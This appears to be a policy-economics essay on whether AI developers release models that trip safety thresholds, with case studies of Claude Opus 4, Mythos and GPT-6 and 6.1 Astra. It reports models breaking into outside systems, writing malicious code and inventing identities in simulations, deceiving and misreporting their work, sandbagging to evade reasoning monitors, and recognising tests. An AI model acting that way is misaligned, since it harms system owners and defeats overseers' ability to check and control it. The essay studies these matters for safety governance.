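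The developer can also use a blocked model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one's outputs. This costs much less than training the smaller model to the same abilities from scratch. Rivals evidently value such outputs too. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for this purpose. A developer that withholds its model can distill it without letting rivals do the same. The smaller model will need its own safety tests, though, because it may also learn the dangerous abilities.

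Finally, a developer can use the model internally. This could be worth more than all the other options, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research.

Whether a company can safely salvage value from an unreleased model by using it internally depends on which threshold the model tripped. If the worry is that terrorists could use it to make a biological weapon, restricting it to a few hundred employees removes most of the danger. But internal use may be the most dangerous option if the model might act against its makers' wishes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's own warning that misaligned models could undermine its research, put weaknesses into its systems or into the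 training of later models, and operate outside its controls.

This kind of harm can occur without a release. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems while the company was testing their hacking skills (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

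The salvage value of internal use must be counted net of the harm it could do. If using the blocked model inside the company earned 500 but carried a quarter of the expected harm of release, or 300, its net value to everyone together would be only 200. The gatekeeper would then do better to release the model, for a net value of 300, and better still to find a safer use worth more than that. A company that ignores the harm would count the full 500, and could present internal use as a cautious alternative to release.

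These options also overlap. A developer that quickly builds a successor on the same base model has less to gain from fixing and releasing the original, so adding all the salvage values together would overstate the total.

### How financing raises the stakes

A developer that could comfortably lose 1,500 on one model might still be unable to delay the model if it had borrowed against expected sales. Computing contracts create a similar difficulty. Anthropic's bills are largely fixed for years ahead, while its income can change within weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month, compared with third-quarter revenue of about $5.6 billion a month.

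Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it does not use it. Its customers have made few commitments, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that the company has been trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. Its remaining contracts with customers were worth about $10.8 billion in June 2026.

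If a developer in this position missed a payment, it could end up defaulting on other obligations too. Anthropic warns investors that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others, which could bring forward the repayment of its debts and threaten its access to computing. A finance director worried about this might see a three-month delay as a threat to the whole company, even though the delay costs only 439 in the example.

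For Anthropic, however, this fear looks exaggerated at the moment. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. With no revenue and no other expenses, that money would cover about 22 months of its computing bills at the current rate. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company bases its commitments on a pessimistic growth forecast so that it can pay if demand falls short. That buffer would also help cover the cost of a model that failed its safety tests. A competitor with less cash and similar contracts would have a much harder time, and so might Anthropic if its growth slowed sharply while its bills kept rising.

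Suppliers and lenders also have a stake in the developer's launches. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that pieces together other companies' filings, reports that one financing vehicle bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A guarantor like this has good reason to want the developer's next model on sale, but it has no role in judging whether the model is safe.

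The pressure to release is probably greatest just before a company sells shares. In November 2026, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, alongside a separate placement worth $26 billion. If news of a blocked model lowered the share price by $2, less than 3%, the main sale would raise $1.65 billion less, which is more than the whole release value of the model in the example.

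But it is hard to predict whether a refusal would lower the price. Investors could take it as a sign that the developer's next models will be unsafe and late, or that the company is well run and has built a powerful model. Jackson thought scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before an OpenAI event for software developers would hurt the company. Some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He also expected people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt. He disagreed with them, but their suspicion makes sense only if a refusal can sometimes be good for business.

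A developer may fear a government order to withdraw a model more than it fears delaying the release itself. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the American government, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could lose it billions in revenue. He saw this as a chilling effect on research, but the fear also gives developers a reason to make their models safer.

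Companies must disclose what could go wrong, so a prospectus might be expected to tell investors plainly what refusing to release a model would cost. In more than 90 pages of risk factors, Anthropic admits that its success depends heavily on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mills's list of the most striking warnings does not include a model blocked by a failed safety test. Mowshowitz reads the company as playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. An explicit warning that the company might withhold a model would help future gatekeepers, because investors who bought shares knowing this would have less cause to complain when it did.

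Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders some freedom to accept such a loss. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. The founders are also due to hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders could not easily replace them for refusing a release. But shareholders could sell their shares, and Anthropic's computing payments would still be due on the same dates.

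## What developers did with models that tripped a threshold

If nothing binds the gatekeeper, the theory predicts that developers will release most of the models they finish, including those that trip a safety threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly faced the decision whether to release such a model at least five times since May 2025. They released some with extra safeguards, offered one only to approved organisations, and shelved one.

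A release alone does not confirm the prediction, because both companies' policies allow a model that trips a threshold to go on sale once its safeguards are good enough. A company that followed its policy perfectly might still release every model it trained. Better evidence would be whether the standard stayed the same once the model existed, and how much the company would have lost by refusing to release it.

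### Claude Opus 4 and its security requirement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under Level 3. Its main worry was that the model could help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for Level 3, so it applied that level's protections as a precaution.

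The company added programs that screen questions and answers about weapons in real time, and it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes a theft slower and easier to notice. But eight days before the release, it had published a new version of the policy in which the Level 3 security requirement no longer covered theft by an employee who already had access to the systems that process the weights.

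Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He also pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees had the access in question.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to change the wording of its own document. An insider with legitimate access is among the hardest thieves to stop, and a company could easily discover that it had promised more than it could deliver. But the reason would have been just as good months earlier, when no finished model was waiting. The change meant that Anthropic no longer had to either show that it could stop such an employee or postpone the launch.

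### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

By 2026, Anthropic was more worried about hacking. Its staff began using a new model, Claude Mythos, on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on AI Futures Notes by the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In April, Anthropic offered a preview of Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It did not offer the model to the public, and said its scaling policy had not required it to withhold the model.

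Mythos Preview therefore counts against a simple version of the prediction, since Anthropic held back a finished and valuable model without being obliged to. But Anthropic did not have to write off its investment, because its staff kept using the model and approved organisations had access to it. These uses could plausibly be worth more than 300, the value at which refusal becomes the better choice for a public-minded gatekeeper in the running example.

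In June, Anthropic split the line into two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with Fable meant for the public. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes the June release as a safer version of Mythos and reports that Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, called the company "deliberately more conservative" with it. The split let Anthropic sell most of what it had built while keeping the most dangerous abilities separate.

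The American government also held back models that summer, using export controls to delay Fable and restricting the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Neither delay was permanent.

AI Futures Notes doubts that holding models back in this way makes anyone safer. If a company withholds a model from the public but lets it help build the next one, the gap between the company's models and those the public knows about keeps growing. The post argues that the decisive moment for the most serious risks comes when a company hands its research over to a model, because that model can shape the goals of its successors. By the time a successor reaches a release gate, it may be too late to intervene. The post recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

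The post acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also argues that Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training, which suggests that gatekeepers can be too strict as well as too lenient. But its larger point applies whenever a developer withholds a model from customers and keeps it for itself.

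### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It said so publicly the next day, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. The company had therefore decided to release Astra, at a date not yet set, before it knew how dangerous the model was or whether the safeguards would work.

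The training run was expensive. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. Renting 100,000 chips would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a day at the rates Epoch AI's researchers assumed, $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, and said in the same post that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just announced that training was complete, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so outsiders had two days to object after learning that it was Critical.

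OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes experiments that provided part of the evidence for the Critical rating. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal but no ideas or advice. Astra had to break into a widely used web browser by finding previously unknown flaws. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had a working attack on the official release. It also found a way to take control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

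Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these failures to argue that Astra fell just short of Critical, which would have exempted it from some of the stricter requirements. It chose the higher rating, which is one of the better reasons to think it took the framework seriously.

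In those four weeks, OpenAI also encrypted its saved copies of the model, isolated its testing environments and paused work that did not meet the new security rules. It began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could operate tools, and the monitors could alert a person to stop it. For the public release, OpenAI extended this monitoring to outside customers, which it said took significant computing power. It warned that harmful actions could still happen before the monitor stepped in.

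OpenAI released most of Astra broadly but limited the abilities that had earned the Critical rating to approved users, much as Anthropic had done by dividing Mythos and Fable. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write a demonstration attack on a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted security workers. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to widen this access later.

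### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI's headline figure for misuse was for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On a fixed set of jailbreaks asking for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had used attacker programs instructed to defeat earlier models to write the prompts, so those models were bound to do badly, and because Astra had trained against attacks of this kind. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise particular tricks.

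The 8.5% that got through may matter more than the improvement, because an attacker can try again. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten prompts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI ran this test with its other defences switched off. When four private firms attacked the full system, they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's private reasoning and the rules of its safeguards, found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI then added defences against them.

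One part of that search used about 200,000 hours of chip time, which would cost only $600,000 even at $3 an hour. The whole effort cost more, but this kind of testing is still cheap compared with a training run, so a developer in a hurry is more likely to run short of time than money.

The other headline figure came from a test of whether Astra would exceed its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios. Those models, which did not include Astra, had been working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI then tested Astra on the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a decoy, or honeypot, planted in the system around them. A model that could not solve its problem might attack the decoy instead.

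GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, attacked the decoy in 55.4% of these tests (56% in the 1 September announcement), while Astra never did. On an updated version of the test later that month, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero. OpenAI stressed that the test involved only two planted services in one unusual kind of exercise, so Astra's score is only weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

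Astra may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the published results cannot rule this out. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. It found that the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

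The British government's AI Security Institute ran a test similar to the honeypot, and Astra did much worse. The Institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious code for a shared software project and invented identities to win the trust of the project's developers. When the instructions were more explicit that the internet was off limits, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Its reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a simulation, so the Institute was unsure how Astra would behave with real targets.

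The Institute published a fuller report on 28 September. According to Jackson, it found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's honeypot test had ranked Astra and its predecessor in the opposite order. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". A LessWrong post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reasonably argues that OpenAI should say "better on the evals" if that is what it means.

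### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This is useful only if the reasoning is candid. To measure how well models can control their reasoning, OpenAI told them to follow an odd rule while thinking, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

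The AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve competition maths problems requiring about 31 minutes of work without writing out any reasoning, compared with less than 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra may have seen some of the problems before.

In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this without being told to. Developers use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so a model that could secretly fail them on purpose would undermine the check before release.

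Some results were reassuring. A monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack on the decoy, which OpenAI had told Astra to attack. Astra also failed to hide its reasoning on problems that it could solve only by writing the steps down. In most of these experiments, it evaded monitors only because the testers had asked it to. The exception is less reassuring, because Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers merely mentioned that a monitor was reading it.

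OpenAI decided to release the model because, on its tests, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. Some of that evidence came from replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and counting serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. The tasks were more realistic than the honeypot because they came from ordinary work, and the gap remained when OpenAI left out cases where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. But this comparison also depended on the models' written reasoning, because OpenAI used a monitor that judged the chain of thought to decide what counted as misbehaviour. A model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

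OpenAI promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit is. If its next model is even harder to monitor, OpenAI will have to set the limit after it has already trained the model.

Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, thought the system card described a model that researchers cannot understand or confidently control. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation using a longer internal report on the safeguards, which included details that could help attackers. The company's leaders then determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

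### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

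OpenAI gave up a valuable model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. The cancellation rules out the strongest form of the prediction, that companies always release the models they train.

The refusal probably cost OpenAI much less than refusing to release GPT-6 Astra would have. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue from a better version. Suppose customers in the running example would pay 1,000 for the old model anyway. Releasing the new one would then add 500 rather than 1,500, and a public-minded gatekeeper facing 1,200 of expected harm would refuse even without an earlier promise. OpenAI also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base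 model, so it kept part of what it had paid for.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a weak test of how it would treat a model that was safe for its customers but dangerous to everyone else. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions would first harm paying customers, by deleting their files or misusing their accounts. Unlike strangers harmed by a model, those customers could take their business elsewhere, so a company that cared only about profit might well shelve it too.

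OpenAI also had reason to be careful when it scrapped the model. Its agents had broken into outside organisations' systems that summer, and Jackson criticises the company for waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that one agent had reached government medical data. He thinks OpenAI was right to scrap the model but that no private company should make such a decision, partly because rivals such as Google and Meta have strong incentives to ignore similar concerns.

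OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra, although the AI Security Institute's report on its simulated attacks came out on the day the company confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody outside the company can say whether the cancelled model was enough worse to deserve different treatment, or whether it is easier to cancel a launch than to withdraw a product people already use.

### Three kinds of outcome

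| Model | What worried the developer | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Help with biological and chemical weapons | Released it with safeguards, after narrowing the security requirement |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Hacking | Restricted it to approved organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Hacking | Split the line and released a safer version |
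| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Hacking, at the Critical level | Released it with safeguards and restricted its advanced hacking abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Deception and exceeding its instructions | Shelved it and kept the base model |

No developer in these cases lost all of the value of releasing its model, and only one finished model was withheld from all customers. This fits the earlier argument that developers will look for the cheapest way to meet a threshold's requirements, and that they can often release a model partially. Thresholds can be useful without blocking a release entirely. If OpenAI had not been worried about Astra's hacking abilities, ordinary users would probably have had full access to them.

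The table leaves out the routine cases. OpenAI rated two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in both hacking and biology, and released them later in September with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. It has become normal to release models that trip the High threshold. When these cases are counted, the great majority of models that trip a threshold go on sale, which is how the companies meant their frameworks to work.

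As the economics would predict, the shelved model was the one whose release would have added the least and whose harm would have fallen most heavily on customers. Mythos Preview fits this prediction less well, since the danger was to people other than its customers and Anthropic could presumably have sold the model widely. The company might have feared liability or a government order, or it might have thought that a public release was wrong.

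### Did the frameworks work?

A defender of the frameworks can point out that they call for safeguards before release, and that the companies added them even when doing so was a burden. OpenAI gave Astra the stricter rating when the evidence was mixed, delayed parts of the work, used computing power to monitor customers' use of the model and restricted access to its most dangerous abilities. It also published results that embarrassed it, including the AI Security Institute's, and cancelled a model a few weeks later. Anthropic applied Level 3 to Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed it, and withheld Mythos Preview when its policy did not require it to.

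A sceptic would reply that OpenAI's framework depends on the word "sufficiently", which OpenAI defined for Astra when the model was nearly finished. The company had already said it would release the model. Apollo had three days, and the AI Security Institute did not have time to finish its main tests of whether Astra could evade monitors. OpenAI accepted a serious loss of monitorability in Astra and promised a limit for later models. Anthropic rewrote its security requirement a week before it had to meet it, and in February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its controls.

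Both accounts predict almost everything that happened, because a careful company and a company under pressure would each add safeguards, test them, declare them sufficient and release the model. The two accounts predict different things only for a case nobody observed, in which the tests went a little worse.

There are also too few cases to tell whether companies released these models because of pressure. Suppose a careful company would judge its safeguards good enough for four in five of the models that trip a threshold, and a company under pressure would do so for nineteen in twenty. If developers had released all five models in the table, that record would be a little over twice as likely from companies under pressure as from careful ones. Since OpenAI shelved one, the actual record is twice as likely from careful companies, and more than nine times as likely if Mythos Preview also counts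 as a refusal. These rates are invented, but a conclusion that changes this much when one model is reclassified is unreliable. The public also hears only about decisions that companies announce or reporters uncover.

To isolate the effect of money already spent, we would want to compare two models with the same test results, one nearly worthless to its developer and the other worth billions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra come closest, but they differed in test results as well as value. Without knowing when OpenAI originally planned to release Astra, outsiders also cannot tell whether the safeguards delayed the launch by months or by days.

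Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which chose the tests, set the passing scores, decided what to publish and controlled how much access and time outside testers had. OpenAI has good reasons to keep parts of its safeguards report secret, but the secrecy also prevents independent readers from judging whether the safeguards were sufficient.

The change to the Opus 4 requirement is the most informative evidence because it doesn't depend on a private judgement, and anyone can compare the two versions of the policy and their dates. It supports the sceptic only modestly, since the old wording may have been unworkable and the new wording sensible. The closest to comparable evidence against the sceptic is OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical despite Irregular's results, because a company determined to avoid trouble could have found a defensible reason for a lower rating.

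## How far this justifies committing before training

The record of 2025 and 2026 cannot settle whether developers bend their thresholds under commercial pressure, so the case for binding them in advance rests largely on argument. Precommitment means fixing a rule before training that no later gatekeeper can reopen case by case. The argument for it goes like this:

1. Once a model exists, a gatekeeper who decides case by case will often release it despite a tripped threshold, because the training bill is sunk.
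2. Developers expect this, so they do less beforehand to make their models safe.
3. A rule written before training can pick out the models that are too dangerous to release.
4. The people whom the rule binds will keep it even when keeping it is expensive.
5. Refusing a release prevents the harm, instead of leaving it for a rival to cause or making something else worse.
6. Therefore gatekeepers should commit before training to refusing any model that trips a threshold.

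In Case B, where the developer skipped its safety spending because it expected leniency, a refusal rule raised society's total from 140 to 325. That calculation assumed a single value for the harm, a test that was never wrong, a rule that nobody broke and a developer without rivals. Changing any of these assumptions changes the answer substantially.

### How large the harm has to be

The example has so far assumed that releasing a tripped model causes expected harm of 1,200. Here that harm is a variable, H. If the gatekeeper releases tripped models, the developer skips the safety investment, three in ten models trip the threshold, and society's expected payoff is 500 − 0.3H. Under a binding refusal rule, the developer invests, and society's expected payoff is 325 whatever the value of H, because no tripped model is released.

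The two totals are equal when H is about 583. Below that, the rule does harm. With H at 300, for example, it blocks models that were worth releasing and costs society 85. (Below 400, even the safety investment is a waste, since it costs 100 and prevents less harm than that.)

Above 1,500, a public-minded gatekeeper would refuse a tripped model without any rule. The developer would foresee the refusal and invest, so the rule would add nothing. This table gives society's total in each case:

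| Expected harm from a tripped model | Public-minded gatekeeper, no rule | Company that ignores the harm, no rule | Binding refusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 410 | 410 | 325 |
| 583 | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| 1,200 | 140 | 140 | 325 |
| 1,400 | 80 | 80 | 325 |
| 2,000 | 325 | −100 | 325 |

Oddly, a public-minded gatekeeper gets a better result when the harm, H, is 2,000 than when it is 1,400, because a refusal is believable only at the higher level. A company that decides for itself and bears none of the harm would release the model at any H. Compared with leaving the decision to such a company, the rule gives a better result whenever H is above 583, and the benefit grows with H. This is the more relevant comparison because most developers are currently their own gatekeepers.

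It is hard to know where a real model falls in the table. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. If a disaster would cost $200 billion, an expected harm between $583 million and $1,500 million corresponds to a probability between 0.3% and 0.75%. Current tests probably couldn't distinguish between those two probabilities. A gatekeeper that trusted itself to refuse the worst models would be relying on its own estimate while everyone who wanted the release argued for a lower one.

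A model's salvage value also narrows the range of H in which the rule helps. If the developer could earn 400 from a blocked model without harming anyone, a public-minded gatekeeper would refuse release whenever H was above 1,100. The rule would then help only when H was between about 517 and 1,100.

### What later tests can add

A gatekeeper bound by a strict rule cannot act on what people learn after the rule is written. Suppose that the harm of 1,200 is only an average, and that tests on a tripped model will show that releasing it would do either 200 or 2,200 of harm, with equal odds. A public-minded gatekeeper would release the model if the harm were 200 and block it if the harm were 2,200. The developer would then face an even chance of losing 1,500 whenever its model trips, so it would make the safety investment. Society would get 0.95 × 1,500 + 0.025 × 1,300 − 1,100 = 357.5, compared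 with 325 if the gatekeeper blocked every tripped model.

Flexibility does better here partly because refusals are common enough to worry the developer. Suppose instead that the harm is 950 in four cases out of five and 2,200 in the fifth, which keeps the average at 1,200. The gatekeeper then refuses only one tripped model in five, the developer skips the investment, and society gets 182.

The quality of the tests matters too. In the equal-odds example, if half of the severe models passed as mild, the gatekeeper would refuse only a quarter of tripped models. The developer would again skip the investment, and society's total would fall to about 193. A developer that runs its own tests has a good reason to let severe models pass as mild.

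*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this trade-off in household saving. It considers people who expect to learn more about their needs later but also expect to be tempted to overspend. The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and under some conditions that minimum is the only rule in the plan. People remain free to save more because they aren't tempted to save too much.

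A gatekeeper tempted to be lenient could use a similar floor, committing to block every tripped model unless tests put the expected harm below 500, while staying free to refuse for other reasons. This rule would produce 357.5 in the equal-odds example and 325 in the other, matching the better approach in each.

It is unclear whether real tests can support such a rule. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests but the risk could still be low or high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models exist.

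Anthropic treats this ambiguity as a reason against fixed thresholds. It is also a reason against relying on judgement, because a gatekeeper with uninformative tests has only the average of 1,200 to go on and releases the model, as in Case B. But an unreliable test also blocks harmless models. At a harm of 1,200, the refusal rule still does better than leniency if it wrongly blocks up to about one harmless model in eight.

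### What a commitment can cover

A developer or regulator could commit to an outcome, such as keeping expected harm below 500. Such a commitment does not go out of date when someone invents a better safeguard, but somebody has to judge after training whether the developer has met it, and by then 1,500 depends on the answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

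Outsiders can check a list of specific tests and safeguards more easily, but the list may contain the wrong items. Anthropic's first policy required a comprehensive round of tests every three months. The company later found that this schedule made teams rush through tests instead of designing better ones, so it extended the interval to six months. Precise rules also produce trivial breaches, such as when Anthropic admitted to finishing one round three days late.

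A minimum delay is easier to enforce because enforcing it only requires checking dates. In the example, the developer makes the safety investment if tripping a threshold costs it more than 400. If a model's earnings halve every six months, a delay of about 2.7 months would cost that much. If they halve every twelve months, the delay would have to be about 5.4 months.

The gatekeeper also has less reason to break this promise than a promise to refuse release outright, since the model may still earn some revenue later. If the model goes out of date quickly, the gatekeeper will soon have little temptation to release it unfixed.

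Finally, a developer could commit money. Suppose it put 450 into a reserve before training and got it back only if the model passed. If the model tripped a threshold, the reserve would pay for safeguards and other safety work. Losing 450 in that case is enough to make the early investment worthwhile. The developer could not recover the reserve by skipping the safeguards, so their cost would also be sunk, which favours safety.

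In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. A reserve would be useless if nobody knew how to fix the model, and a company might label ordinary research as safety work. Even so, a deadline and a sum of money seem harder to reinterpret later than a word like "sufficient".

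### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has the longest history of trying to bind itself. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to stop scaling up its models or hold back new ones if its safety procedures fell behind. According to Williams and Freund, the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe.

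Hubinger (2023), who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft the policy, explained in *RSPs are pauses done right* why a company might accept such terms. The strictest conditions applied only to future models, and companies give up possible future value more readily than money they already have. This is a good reason to ask for commitments early, but it also implies that a company will want to escape them once the future value has become present revenue.

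Some readers of Hubinger's post anticipated this. One objected that companies could break their promises if they feared losing the race. Another suggested that each company publish two policies, one it would follow alone and a stricter one it would follow if others agreed.

The promise then weakened in stages. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This version narrowed the security requirement eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4.

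Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic promised to keep its existing Level 3 protections whatever its rivals did, and moved the more demanding measures into a list of industry-wide recommendations. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as non-binding. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic previously started with strict requirements that it could relax if others did not match them, whereas it now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

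Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and had written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change mainly as a correction of design mistakes, but he credits the old policy with one partial success. Making models resistant to jailbreaks that seek help with weapons took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have done it as well without a public requirement. The refusal rule has the same effect in Case C, where the threat of a blocked release brings forward safety spending.

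Most people took the next level to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

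The example partly supports him. At a harm of 1,200, the refusal rule beats leniency only if spending 100 on safety lowers the chance that the model trips the threshold from 0.3 to below about 0.17. If the spending lowers the chance only to 0.2, the developer still invests, the rule blocks one model in five, and society gets 100 instead of the 140 it would get under leniency. If no amount of safety spending helps, the rule can improve on leniency only by stopping the developer from training, which is better when the chance of a trip is above about 0.42. An unachievable requirement can therefore still be right if the danger is likely enough, but it then amounts to a decision not to train.

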